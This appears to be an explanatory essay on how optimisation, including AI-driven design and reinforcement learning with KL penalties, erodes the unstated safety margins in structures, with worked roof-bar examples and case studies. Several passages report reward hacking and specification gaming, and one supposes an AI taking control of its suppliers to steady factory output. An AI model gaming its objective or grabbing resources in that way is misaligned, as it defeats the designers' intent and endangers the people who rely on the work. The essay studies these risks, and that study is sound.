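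Suppose the bar's designer knows only that the standard deviation is between 10 and 20 kilonewtons. In the worst case, 20, limiting the probability of failure to one in a million requires a cross-section of about 780 square millimetres, a safety factor of 1.95. That bar would survive the 180-kilonewton mistake.

Someone still has to choose the set of possibilities. Suppose the designer trusts the average of 100 and the standard deviation of 15 but allows a distribution of any shape. In the worst case, given by Cantelli's inequality, the bar would need a cross-section of about 60,400 square millimetres to keep the chance of failure at one in a million. That is roughly 100 times what the code requires, and nobody would build it. The engineer has to rule out some possibilities as too far-fetched to design for, and the margin that remains depends heavily on that judgement.

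### Dangers without a probability

The philosophers Doorn and Hansson (2011) argue in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* that probabilistic design and safety factors are complementary. They think probabilistic analysis is particularly useful for setting priorities and judging the effect of a safety measure. In most applications, however, too much is uncertain for it to give an objective probability of failure. Safety factors remain indispensable against dangers whose probability nobody can meaningfully estimate.

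The 180-kilonewton mistake is a danger of this sort. It happened because someone hung the wrong thing from the roof, and measurements of normal loads don't show how often that happens. The bell curve would put the chance of such a load at about 1 in 20 million, which the optimiser would be right to ignore, but that figure covers only ordinary fluctuations.

The designer could try adding the mistake to the objective. A bar that can just hold 180 kilonewtons needs 720 square millimetres of steel and costs about 55 units more overall than the 652-square-millimetre bar. At a million units per failure, the extra steel is worthwhile if the chance of the mistake is greater than about 1 in 18,000. Probably nobody could know whether the true chance is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, so the optimiser's answer would be precise but would depend on a guess.

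The result also depends on the choice of distribution, and test data often cannot identify the right one. The calculation assumed a bell curve. Under a lognormal distribution with the same average and standard deviation but a longer tail of high values, the 652 square millimetre bar fails about 1 time in 2,500, roughly 30 times as often as the designer calculated. The best bar then has an area of about 724 square millimetres and a safety factor of 1.81.

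People can also change their behaviour in response to a design. Hansson cites evidence that drivers with better brakes drove faster or braked later. Workers could similarly put heavier loads on a stronger roof bar if they came to trust it. A designer cannot estimate that effect from the loads on earlier, weaker bars.

Hansson also gives the example of Sweden's plan to seal nuclear waste in copper canisters, surround them with clay and bury them deep in rock. He says the usual standards of probabilistic analysis would not require the whole series of barriers. The whole series is there because the analysis may be wrong, as with the lifeboats on his unsinkable ship. An optimiser that minimised cost subject to a limit on the calculated risk could therefore treat one of the barriers as surplus.

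Not all reliability specialists think this limitation is permanent. In *Reliability based structural design*, Vrouwenvelder argues that a Bayesian approach, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief that evidence can revise, can in principle handle every uncertainty. But he notes that engineers still use other safety concepts, including design for robustness. Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014) question whether probability alone is enough for assessing risk, and discuss alternatives such as ranges of probabilities and qualitative methods.

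A good reply in defence of probability is that choosing a safety factor also requires a judgement about likelihood. Whoever chooses a factor of 1.5 instead of 15 must have some idea, however rough, of how likely the unlisted dangers are, or they could not say that 1.5 was enough. Engineers make that judgement once for many designs, and base it partly on long experience.

The practical case for keeping both is stronger than the philosophical one. Suppose the designer who believed the standard deviation was 10 kilonewtons must also follow a code that requires a factor of 1.5. The optimiser must then choose 600 square millimetres instead of 572. The rule wastes about 20 units if the designer was right, but saves about 1,600 if the true figure is 15. A designer with the correct model would choose 652 anyway, so the rule would add no cost. A fixed minimum protects against some errors in the model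 without anyone having to identify them, although a factor of 1.5 would not be enough for the 180-kilonewton mistake.

### Stopping at the first acceptable design

The discussion so far has assumed that the system searches until it finds the best design. Limiting the search is another way to protect what the objective leaves out. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several works that discuss limiting a system's optimisation because its objective may be wrong. The simplest limit is Simon's satisficing rule, under which the system accepts the first design that is good enough.

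In *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, Clausen and Cantwell somewhat hesitantly classify safety factors as a form of satisficing. One of their examples is the rule that drivers should stay three seconds behind the car in front. A driver could weigh the value of arriving sooner against the chance of a crash, but three seconds is safe enough and easy to check. A required safety factor of 1.5 works in much the same way.

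They also point out that a rule for stopping a search doesn't specify how to conduct it, and the size of the margin depends on how the search is conducted. Suppose a catalogue has bars from 300 to 1,200 square millimetres in steps of 100, and a system accepts the first bar it tries that has a factor of at least 1.5. If it starts with the heaviest bar, it accepts that one, with a factor of 3. If it starts with the lightest, it rejects the bars of 300, 400 and 500 and accepts the 600, which has no margin beyond the requirement. If it tries the bars in random order, the accepted bar will average 900 square millimetres and a factor of 2.25, the same as the engineer's stock bar.

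The rule and the standard of acceptability are the same in every case, and only the order in which options are tried differs. To predict whether a satisficer will leave spare capacity, one therefore also has to know where it starts and in which direction it moves. An engineer who starts with the beam from the last project and checks that it passes is likely to keep a generous margin. Software that starts with too little material and adds more until the part passes will keep almost none.

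The margin also depends on what the designer does after reaching an acceptable level. Clausen and Cantwell describe a variation in which the stopping rule applies to one quality at a time. Once a drug is safe enough, for example, its developers can stop looking for safer versions and start making it cheaper. Under this rule, designing the bar becomes the least-weight problem again, because a factor of 1.5 is safe enough and all further effort goes into saving steel. A system that stops improving safety at an adequate level can therefore still remove all the unstated margin.

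The usual justification for stopping early may also be weaker for AI. Clausen and Cantwell endorse an objection by the philosopher Henry Richardson, who asks how it can be rational to accept a merely good-enough option when one knows a better one is available. An engineer can answer that looking for the better option takes time and money. That answer is much less convincing when software can check another thousand bars in a second, so a developer would need some other reason to make the system stop.

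Nor does giving a system a modest target guarantee that it will stop once it gets there. *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, imagines an AI that must keep the output of a factory at 15 widgets. Its score is −(*v* − 15)², where *v* is the number of widgets. On average, that score equals

−(variance of *v*) − (average of *v* − 15)²

so after bringing the average to 15, the system can still improve its score by making the output steadier. It might build excess capacity to guard against disruptions, or take control of its suppliers. This is strong optimisation that creates a margin, because spare capacity helps the system to meet its target. For the roof bar, an objective that counted only the chance of failure and ignored the cost of steel would lead to the thickest bar that would fit.

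Most design tasks for AI agents lie between these extremes. Berger and colleagues, for instance, asked their agents for a factor of safety between 2 and 5. For the roof bar, that range would allow any area from 800 to 2,000 square millimetres. The instruction to use as little material as possible should push an agent towards 800, but an agent that accepted its first passing design could stop anywhere in the range. Its margin would then depend largely on its first proposal. A system that learned from human designs with generous margins would probably start high, and limits on how far it could depart from human choices would tend to keep it there.

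## Why optimised structures can fail below their calculated strength

The optimised roof bar kept a real factor of safety of 1.5 because its strength was calculated correctly. Many structures are weaker than calculated, and optimisation can increase the difference. It can make a structure more sensitive to small flaws, and it tends to select designs whose strength the software has overestimated. In either case, removing margin reduces safety by more than the calculated factor indicates.

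### Small flaws in thin structures

A slender part under compression can buckle, meaning it suddenly bows or crumples sideways. Most structures can buckle in several patterns, or modes, each with its own critical load. A stiffened panel (a thin sheet with ribs along it), for example, can bow as a whole or wrinkle between the ribs.

Suppose a designer has a fixed weight of metal for such a panel. Moving metal from the sheet into taller ribs raises the load at which the whole panel bows but lowers the load at which the sheet wrinkles. The panel with the highest calculated strength is the one that bows and wrinkles at the same load. Both limits are then active constraints, like the strength limit on the roof bar.

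In 1972 the British engineer Michael Thompson warned that optimisation of this kind can create instability, and he later wrote about its dangers with Giles Hunt. The instability comes from interaction between buckling modes. *On optimisation of structures under stability constraints* (Kouhia, Pajunen and Poutala, 2016) explains that a stiffened plate with two well-separated buckling loads bends when it buckles but continues to carry load. When the two loads are close together, the modes can combine into a highly unstable one, and the plate loses strength as soon as it starts to buckle. A small dent can then trigger collapse well below the calculated load.

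The Dutch engineer Warner Koiter worked out the effect of such flaws in his doctoral thesis of 1945. One of his results covers structures that buckle in a single mode, equally easily in either direction, and lose strength as the buckle grows. Engineers call this the unstable symmetric case:

(1 − λ)^(3/2) = (3√3/2) · √(−b) · ε · λ

Here λ is the buckling load of the flawed structure divided by that of a perfect one. The flaw size, ε, is the flaw's depth divided by the wall thickness, and the formula assumes the flaw has the same shape as the buckling mode. The number *b* describes how the load changes just after buckling. It is negative in the unstable case, and the more negative it is, the faster the structure loses strength.

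With *b* = −1 and a flaw a tenth as deep as the wall is thick, the right-hand side is about 0.26λ, and the equation holds when λ is about 0.68. A flaw of 0.2 millimetres in a 2-millimetre wall therefore removes almost a third of the strength. If the designer calculated a factor of safety of 1.5 for the perfect shape, the real factor is about 1.03.

The smallest flaws reduce strength disproportionately. When *b* is −1, a flaw one hundredth of the wall thickness reduces strength by 8%, and a flaw one tenth of the thickness reduces it by 32%. When *b* is −0.1, the larger flaw reduces it by 17%.

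Koiter's formula is for a single mode, and two modes at the same load can be worse. *Shock-Sensitivity in Shell-Like Structures* (2015) gives the energy of a stiffened plate in Hunt's analysis of coupled buckling:

V = Ax³ + Bxy² − p(Cx² + Dy²) + Ex₀x + Fy₀y

The amplitudes of the two modes are *x* and *y*, the matching flaws are *x*₀ and *y*₀, and *p* measures how far the load is from the buckling load. The capital letters are constants for the plate. Because the leading terms are cubic, the loss of strength grows with the square root of the flaw. In Koiter's symmetric case, it grows with the two-thirds power. For a flaw of 0.0001, the square root is 0.01 and the two-thirds power is about 0.002. The constants also affect the loss, but for a small enough flaw the square root always gives the larger loss.

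Not every optimised structure is fragile. Ohsaki and Ikeda (2007), in *Stability and Optimization of Structures*, warn that optimised structures often become more sensitive to imperfections, but they also describe an optimised dome of straight bars that was less sensitive than a non-optimal one. *The Origin of Imperfection Sensitivity in the Buckling of Cylindrical Shells* (2026) traces the extreme sensitivity of thin cylinders to the mechanics of the shell itself, so even an unoptimised cylinder has this weakness.

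### Designing for the flaws

An engineer could reply that the calculation should include flaws, and Kouhia and his co-authors show what happens when it does. They modelled a column of fixed length, varying its width and the strength of its steel, and set its cost proportional to the steel's volume times its strength. In what they call the naive version of the problem, the column is assumed to have a perfect shape and only has to avoid yielding and buckling. They chose the design that would yield and buckle at exactly the design load, which is a slender column of strong steel.

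A stockier column of weaker steel would have cost the same under that formula, so the naive problem gave no reason to avoid the slender one. They then required the column to carry its load even if it initially leaned by 0.005 radians, or 5 millimetres per metre of height, and asked for low sensitivity as well as low cost. The best design was now the stockiest one, in the weakest steel allowed.

A deliberate flaw can make a structure stronger. In *Enhancing the Performance of Slender Structures with Geometric Constraints*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues started with a small L-shaped aluminium frame sized so that it buckled and its material failed at the same load, 570 newtons. They altered its shape very slightly, towards a bent shape that is stable and can carry more. The altered frames no longer became unstable, and some carried more than the original. The smallest alteration that worked gave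 the best performance, but a manufacturing flaw in the opposite direction could cancel it. They therefore considered a somewhat larger alteration more practical, which amounts to a margin against such flaws.

*Probabilistic buckling of imperfect hemispherical shells containing a distribution of defects* (2022) reports that engineers can predict a thin shell's strength accurately when they know the geometry of its defect in detail. Designers don't have that information before the shell is made, and small local differences in a defect can produce large differences in strength. NASA has therefore relied largely on knockdown factors, which reduce a shell's theoretical strength to a level based on many past tests.

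A knockdown factor works as a required margin, so an optimiser has to meet it. But the factor comes from tests on shells that people had already built. If a search produces an unfamiliar shape, the old factor may be too lenient or too strict, and somebody has to test the shape to find out.

### The optimizer's curse

Flaws aside, choosing the best of many designs leads to overestimates of strength. Suppose a program scores 100 equally strong designs, and each score has a random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5%. The designer picks the design with the highest score, which is highest only because its error was the most favourable.

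Suppose an optimiser compares 100 equally strong designs, and the errors in its strength estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5%. The largest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the middle, so the highest estimate will be about 12.5% too high. If the design with that estimate has a calculated factor of safety of 1.5, its real factor is about 1.33 (1.5 ÷ 1.125).

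The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) gives a short proof. The chosen design scores at least as high as the truly best design, but its true value is no higher. Its score therefore overestimates its true value by at least as much as the best design's score does. If the scores are unbiased, the best design's overestimate averages zero, so on average the chosen design can't turn out better than its score, and it will usually turn out worse.

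The curse grows with the number of designs, though more and more slowly. The table assumes equally strong designs and independent errors of 5%.

| Designs compared | Average overestimate of the winner | Real factor if the calculated factor is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1.50 |
| 10 | 7.7% | 1.39 |
| 100 | 12.5% | 1.33 |
| 10,000 | 19.3% | 1.26 |
| 1,000,000 | 24.3% | 1.21 |

The expected overestimate is largest when the designs are equally strong. When one design is clearly better than the rest, it tends to be chosen on merit, and the error in its estimate matters less. However, this reduces the overestimate by less than Smith and Winkler first reported. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the expected overestimate from 0.22 to 0.54 standard deviations.

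The curse is also weaker when designs share the same errors. If a program overestimates every design's strength by 5%, the ranking doesn't change, and choosing among more designs adds no further error. Nearly identical shapes will probably have similar errors too, so the errors in a million small variations on one bracket are not independent. The last rows of the table therefore probably overstate the effect for a search that stays close to one shape.

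Minimising weight has the same effect. The software keeps the lightest design that passes, and a design that is slightly too weak passes if the software overestimates its strength by enough.

Something similar happens inside a single structure. Suppose an optimiser gives each of 100 parts a calculated safety factor of exactly 1.5, again with independent errors of 5% in the strength estimates. The part whose strength it has overestimated most will have a real factor of about 1.33. If engineers had instead used one size throughout, as in many of the British buildings, only the few most heavily loaded parts would be near the limit. A large overestimate would then usually affect a part with capacity to spare.

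The curse and the flaws can also combine. If the winner of 100 designs is a thin shell with Koiter's flaw of a tenth, and the program scored only perfect shapes, its calculated safety factor of 1.5 falls to 1.5 × 0.68 ÷ 1.125, or about 0.91, so it would fail below its expected load.

Smith and Winkler propose moving each score towards what one would have expected before the analysis. In principle, this Bayesian correction removes the optimiser's curse. But Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probabilities would come from, which is a serious problem for a new kind of structure.

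He suggests setting a minimum acceptable value and choosing the option that can tolerate the largest error and still reach it. For a single option,

robustness = (estimated value − required value) ÷ typical error

Suppose the required safety factor is 1.5. Design A has an estimated factor of 1.8 with a typical error of 0.3, and design B has 1.7 with a typical error of 0.1. Dividing each design's surplus over 1.5 by its typical error gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 2, so B ranks higher even though A looks stronger. A design that an optimiser has trimmed to exactly 1.5 scores zero. Ben-Haim calls this approach robust-satisficing. It means accepting a good-enough result and then looking for the safest way to get it, so it tends to preserve margin where the simpler satisficing rule might not.

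A more familiar precaution is to analyse the chosen design again with an independent, more accurate method. That method's errors did not affect which design was chosen, so they don't tend to overstate its strength. This works less well if the designer keeps submitting new optimised designs until one passes.

### Fast learned approximations

Finite-element analysis can take hours, so engineers increasingly train a faster model, called a surrogate, on past analyses and search with that instead. The search can then compare far more designs, which strengthens the curse. A surrogate is also least reliable for designs unlike its training examples, and a search for extreme performance tends to lead to such designs.

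*Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design* (Yeh, 2026) measured the resulting error. The task was to choose the layer thicknesses and ceramic material of a power module, a switching component used in electric vehicles. Yeh ran 60 full analyses, each taking about 2.9 hours, and used 48 to train the surrogates and 12 to test them. Each run of the main optimisers then used 20,000 surrogate predictions. Yeh ran the full analysis on 13 of the designs these optimisers selected.

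The surrogate for warping was accurate, with an average error of 0.5%, but the surrogate for stress in the brittle ceramic layer underestimated the stress by 26% at the designs that two of the optimisers chose for their low stress. The true stress in those designs was about 36% higher than predicted, so a calculated safety factor of 1.5 against cracking would really be about 1.1.

Many of the selected designs were at the edges of the permitted range, where there were few training examples. Yeh added the checked designs to the training set and repeated the search. After two rounds, the error at the lowest-stress designs was about 10%. Even then, no design the optimisers found had lower ceramic stress than the best of the original 60, so the apparent improvement had come from the surrogate's errors.

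The search accounts for only part of the 26%. The stress surrogate was already poor on the 12 test designs, where it explained only about a third of the variation. Yeh also warns that the stress measure depends on how finely the analysis divides the part. Refining this mesh changed the measure by up to 16% in either direction. The study is therefore better evidence for the direction of the error than for its exact size.

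Part of the problem may lie in how engineers train surrogates. *The norm, not the labels* (2026) notes that engineers usually train and compare surrogates on displacement error, although they judge parts with holes and cut-outs on stress. In its two-dimensional tests, training on an energy measure closely related to stress more than halved the stress error. A surrogate can therefore predict displacement accurately but still be poor at predicting stress, which determines the safety factor.

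The same pattern appears in other fields. *HFORD* (2026), on components for high-frequency chips, describes an "optimization illusion", in which a surrogate does well on held-out examples but is badly wrong about the design the search finally chooses. In *Physics-Informed Uncertainty Enables Reliable AI-driven Design* (2026), searching with a surrogate alone did much worse than searching with full simulation when the target was to block a band of frequencies, but about as well when the target was to let a band through. The paper suggests this difference arose because designs that let a band through were more common in the design space, so the search could stay near the training examples.

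Checking designs during the search helps more than checking them at the end. *WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared search methods for aircraft wings, using a surrogate model that takes about a second and an airflow simulation that averages 30 hours of processor time. One method searched with the surrogate alone, then sent its 32 best wings to the full simulation. Depending on the lift required, 0% to 37% of those simulations gave a valid result. When simulation results also guided the search, 4% to 77% of simulations did.

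An invalid result here means that the software could not build a usable mesh or complete the airflow calculation. Yang and colleagues note that such a wing may still be physically possible, so the experiment measures how often a search produces designs whose predicted performance can't be checked. They also tested AI agents. In one run, an agent found that the surrogate's predictions were too optimistic and added a penalty for wings unlike those in the source data. The ratio of lift to drag in the full simulation then rose slightly, from 33.15 to 33.40. The agent had a reason to add the penalty because it could see the full simulation's results and the penalty improved its score, a reason it would not have had if it saw only the surrogate's predictions.

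### Hartford and Sleipner

Two well-known failures involved computer analysis and a design with little spare strength. Early on 18 January 1978, the roof of the Hartford Civic Center in Connecticut collapsed under snow, a few hours after about 5,000 people had watched a basketball game there. The roof was a space frame, a three-dimensional grid of steel bars, about 91 by 110 metres. Its engineers had relied on computer analysis to justify an unusual design that reportedly saved half a million dollars.

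Lev Zetlin Associates, the consultancy that investigated for the city, concluded that the frame had begun to fail as soon as it was complete. The computer model assumed that braces held the 9-metre bars of the top layer at their midpoints, but the braces along the edges of the roof did not do this effectively. The elastic buckling load of a bar falls with the square of its unbraced length, so a bar without an effective midpoint brace has a quarter of its calculated strength. The designers had also underestimated the weight of the frame by about a fifth.

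Other investigators disagreed about the details. One firm thought the cross-shaped bars had twisted rather than bowed, and an insurer's consultant blamed a faulty weld. But the frame had sagged about twice as much as the analysis predicted during construction, which was a clear warning. The engineers replied that some discrepancy was to be expected.

The Hartford roof failed mostly because of plain error. An ordinary safety margin would not have covered a fourfold mistake in the strength of the edge bars, and a heavier roof with the same bracing might have failed too. The economical design contributed by making the roof depend so heavily on its braces that a small departure from the assumed structure greatly weakened it, as with a finely tuned panel.

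The concrete base of Sleipner A, a Norwegian gas platform, sank in a fjord near Stavanger on 23 August 1991 while its builders were lowering it in the water for a test. Nobody died, but the loss was about 700 million dollars. The base was a cluster of hollow cells, and a wall had cracked where the cells met, letting in water faster than the pumps could remove it.

Investigators from the Norwegian research organisation SINTEF found two causes. The finite-element model represented that part of the wall badly and underestimated the shear forces by 47%. The steel reinforcement there was also poorly anchored. A more careful analysis after the accident predicted failure at a depth of 62 metres, close to the 65 metres at which the wall failed.

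An underestimate of 47% means the true force was about 1.9 times the calculated one. The steel beams in Moynihan and Allwood's audit had an average utilisation of 0.40. An error of that size would raise a beam with average utilisation to 0.76 (0.40 × 1.9), and it would still meet its code. The Sleipner wall had no such reserve. Its designers had good reason to keep the walls thin, because a base that was too heavy would not float properly.

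Unstated margin might therefore have saved Sleipner, at least if the reinforcement had been properly anchored, but it probably would not have been enough at Hartford. When each wall is sized closely to its calculated force, as an optimiser would size it, an error in the analysis can produce a weak wall, although the investigators did not blame an optimisation algorithm for either failure. As the cost of delay mounted, the engineers of Sleipner's replacement base designed it largely with hand methods from the 1970s instead of waiting for new computer results. It was in place by 1993.

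## What learning from human designs could preserve, in theory

An AI system that learns from human designs may pick up their safety margins along with everything else, even if nobody tells it to leave any. This inheritance argument has five premises:

1. Human designs contain margins.
2. The training data show those margins.
3. The model learns when a part needs a margin, and not only what a sturdy part looks like.
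4. Later training and search do not override the habit.
5. The user does not ask for the lightest possible design.

If one of these is false for a particular system, its designs may still have margins, but for some other reason.

### What a drawing records

The audits of British beams support the first premise for ordinary buildings, though not for aircraft.

It is less clear that the training data show the margins. A margin depends on both a part and its load, but most drawings and computer-aided design (CAD) files describe only the part. The stock roof bar of 900 square millimetres has a factor of safety of 2.25 if it carries 100 kilonewtons. The same bar might carry 150 kilonewtons in another building, where its factor would be 1.5. The two drawings would be identical, so a model trained on them could learn that roof bars are often this thick but not how much of the thickness is spare.

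Some drawings contain enough information to infer the load. A floor plan labelled as an office shows the spans, and the design code specifies a load for offices. A bracket in a CAD library usually has no such context. Textbooks are more informative because a worked example states the load, the strength and the safety factor together. However, they mostly teach the factors that codes require, which a working check would protect anyway. Unstated margins, such as the surplus from repeating a beam size across a floor, rarely appear in worked examples. They are mainly found in drawings, where the loads are missing.

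A model that reproduces sturdy parts may still fail to match them to their loads. If it had learned only the usual bar size, it would specify 900 square millimetres even for a load of 200 kilonewtons. The safety factor would then be 1.13, which fails the code. At 50 kilonewtons, the same bar would have a factor of 4.5 and waste most of its steel. To preserve the engineers' safety margins rather than just their usual sizes, the model has to learn how thickness varies with load, which requires examples that include loads.

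The architects Carlo Ratti and Mario Carpo, writing in the L.A. Times in August 2026, describe generative AI as an imitation machine that transforms what it has absorbed rather than simply copying it. Their examples are changes of style, such as redoing a modernist house in a rural vernacular. Such a change can alter which walls carry the roof, and nothing would lead a model that has learned only appearances to move the spare strength to those walls.

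Nor is human surplus always worth inheriting, since a faithful imitator would also put most of it in lightly loaded beams.

### Choosing from the best human-like designs

Even if a model has learned the human range of designs well, including their safety margins, its developer will probably want designs that are better than average. In a paper for a 2016 workshop, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a way to get them while limiting the risk. Her quantilizer ranks human-like options by the stated objective and picks one at random from the top fraction, *q*. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), calls this a formalisation of satisficing. A quantilizer's margin depends on what people usually do, whereas a simple satisficer's depends on the order in which it tries the options.

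Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the central property:

Q(*a*) ≤ D(*a*) ÷ *q*

Here D(*a*) is the probability that a human would choose design *a*, and Q(*a*) is the probability that the quantilizer would. The quantilizer chooses only from a fraction *q* of what humans would choose, so it is at most 1/*q* times as likely as a human to choose any given design. If 1 human design in 1,000 is unsafe, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 will produce an unsafe one at most 1 time in 100. With *q* = 0.01, the limit is 1 in 10.

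Suppose human engineers' designs for the roof bar have cross-sections that average 900 square millimetres, with a standard deviation of 100 and a normal distribution. A quantilizer that ranks them by lightness, with *q* = 0.1, chooses from the lightest 10%, those below about 772 square millimetres. Its choices average about 725 square millimetres, which gives a safety factor of 1.81 and keeps roughly 40% of the human margin above the required 1.5. With *q* = 0.01, the average factor falls to 1.58.

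Ranking by weight tends to produce the worst case, in which the limit of 1/*q* is reached. About 1.3 human bars in 1,000 would be thinner than the 600 square millimetres that the code requires. These are the lightest bars, so they all fall in the lightest tenth and make up 1.3% of it. A check on the required factor would remove them, but not bars that were too weak for a reason the check did not cover.

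*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an online essay, describes the usual way to approximate a quantilizer, which is to have a model generate *n* designs and keep the best. An unsafe design can win only if at least one of the *n* is unsafe, and the chance of that is at most *n* times the chance that a single design is unsafe. With 10 samples and 1 unsafe design in 1,000, the bound is again 1 in 100. With 1,000 samples the bound is 1,000 × 1/1,000, or 1, which is uninformative because no probability can be greater than 1. The exact chance that at least one of the 1,000 is unsafe is 63%. If unsafe designs score best, perhaps because they are lightest, the system will choose one 63% of the time. Software that can size a thousand bars in a second would generate that many samples in about a second, and so lose the protection that human habit provides.

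The essay adds that quantilizers gain little performance for so much computing, so they may not be able to compete with larger models trained for longer. A reader replied that a greater danger is that the human examples were never safe enough. If 1 engineering design in 20 in the training data were unsafe, a *q* of 0.1 would guarantee only that at most half of the output was unsafe.

Carey's guarantee also requires the demonstrations to show whatever the objective leaves out. *When to use quantilization* explains that a teacher may forget to list some possible failures, but ought not to forget the mistakes they often make themselves. This is close to the inheritance argument. An engineer who writes a brief for the lightest bracket may forget to ask for spare strength, but the engineer's own brackets have it. The brief omits the harm from failure, which can lower a design's value but never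 raise it. According to Carey's theorems, quantilization gives the best guarantee in such cases. If the objective also leaves out benefits that could be arbitrarily large, the guarantee disappears.

Carey tested the idea on three simulated tasks: driving a car out of a valley, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing pinball. Carey deliberately gave the first two the wrong objectives. The robot, for example, scored points for leaning forward. Reinforcement learning exploited the objective in all three tasks and performed badly on the real goal. The quantilizers did better, but only one, on the hopping task, clearly beat plain imitation. On the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The experiments support staying close to human examples more than they support selecting the best of them.

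MIRI also reports that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and designing a structure involves many choices. Suppose a system sizes the beams, columns and connections of a frame separately, each time from the lightest tenth of human practice. If human engineers made those choices independently, only 1 in 1,000 of their frames would be that light in all three respects, but the system would produce such a frame every time. A column that is rather thin by human standards may be safe because the connections around it are usually generous, but this system would make the connections light too.

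### Penalties for leaving the original model

Developers of language models more often use a looser tie. They first train a model to imitate human text, then apply reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from that original model. In simplified form, they choose the new model π to

maximise average *R* − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where *R* is the reward, π₀ is the original model and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π₀) over the new model's outputs. It is zero when the two models behave identically. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the standard solution:

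π\*(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) × exp(*R*(*y*)/β)

The original probability of each design *y* is multiplied by a number that grows exponentially with the design's reward. This number grows faster when β is smaller.

Suppose the original model sizes roof bars as the human engineers did, with an average of 900 square millimetres. The reward falls by 1 for each square millimetre of steel, β is 100, and a check discards any bar under 600. The best trade-off is an average of about 806 square millimetres, which gives a safety factor of 2.0. Longer training would not make the bars thinner than that while β and the original model stayed the same, so a fixed penalty can preserve a good deal of unstated margin.

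A KL penalty protects less against rare disasters than a quantilizer does, because KL is an average. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 has a KL of log 10, or 2.3, and raises a danger of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 at most. Another model with the same KL could produce the unsafe designs 43% of the time, if the reward favoured them. A comment on *Explained Simply Quantilizers* also compares the two, noting that ordinary language-model training already includes a KL penalty. It says Taylor's distinctive contribution was a proof that, if all one knows is that a base policy has a limited expected loss, no other method gives more reward than a quantilizer for the same worst-case expected loss.

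*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that a KL penalty does not protect against occasional huge errors in the reward. Suppose the original model produces an odd shape once in a million tries, and a fault in the simulator gives that shape an enormous score. Producing it 1% of the time adds only about 0.08 to the KL, so a large enough error will outweigh the penalty. Capping the score prevents this. The reward in *PhyCAD*, for example, stops counting spare capacity above 10%.

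The original model may also be a poor guide to what a careful person would do. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that a KL penalty becomes unreliable for advanced systems when the original model only predicts what a trusted person would do. They concede that current systems were too weak to show exactly this failure, but they found some signs of it when they trained a language model. In engineering, the worry would be greatest for unfamiliar structures, where designers also know least about what could go wrong. A model trained on thousands of school building designs can predict with confidence that engineers would not use very thin columns. Its predictions for a new kind of structure would be less certain, so the penalty for thin columns would be smaller.

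### How developers have loosened the tie

In 2025 several developers dropped the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system, calls it unnecessary because a model that learns to reason at length can end up very different from the original. A survey, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), lists others who left it out and still reported strong results. The developers of the Skywork-OR1 model tested the penalty and found it kept the model so close to the original that its score on a mathematics test stopped improving. Two other teams in the survey kept the penalty and also reported large gains.

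Other developers keep a penalty but change the model they measure it against. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA researchers trained a small reasoning model with a β of only 0.0001. Even that penalty increasingly limited the updates as training went on, so they periodically replaced the reference model with a recent version of the model in training. A fixed reference can penalise what they call "beneficial divergence". For one of the models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), developers used a β of 0.001 and replaced the reference every 400 steps.

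Each time the reference is replaced, the model can move away from human practice again. The table continues the roof-bar example, assuming that each round reaches the best trade-off and that its result becomes the reference for the next.

| Rounds of training | Average cross-section (mm²) | Average factor of safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 806 | 2.01 |
| 2 | 729 | 1.82 |
| 3 | 680 | 1.70 |
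| 5 | 637 | 1.59 |
| 10 | 614 | 1.53 |

Ten rounds have the same effect as one round with a penalty a tenth as strong. Each round moves the model only a little, but the ten together remove nearly all of the unstated margin.

Developers report small values of β. With a β of 0.001, the ideal solution multiplies the likelihood of one design relative to another that scores 0.01 lower by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Real training stops well short of that solution and often rescales the rewards, so this figure illustrates how weak the penalty could be in principle rather than its effect in practice.

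*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a pressure much like the one to save steel: a language model is rewarded for reasoning more briefly, with a moving reference to keep it from suddenly learning to stop too early. When the researchers applied this pressure to the whole response, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by about 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The model sometimes left out formatting that the checker required or dropped zeros from long numbers, so the researchers exempted the final answer from the pressure. An engineer could similarly exempt a margin from weight reduction, but only after identifying it, and it would then be a required margin.

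*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) gives reasons to limit how far training moves a model from the original. The paper concerns image generators, the type of model that some researchers use to lay out shear walls. It warns that drifting from the original increases the risk of reward hacking, in which a model exploits errors in its reward. Keeping the model very close to the original makes training more stable, but it also slows learning and can pull the model towards poor images if the original was weak.

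*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues think reward hacking often involves sharp peaks, where a small change in behaviour greatly changes the score, so their method steers training towards flatter regions. It did better than a KL penalty in their tests on language models. It would probably do little to preserve unstated margin, because the reward for removing steel rises smoothly as the bar gets thinner, with no sharp peak to avoid. Ackermann and colleagues also do not claim that their method prevents a model from settling in a flat region where the reward is wrong.

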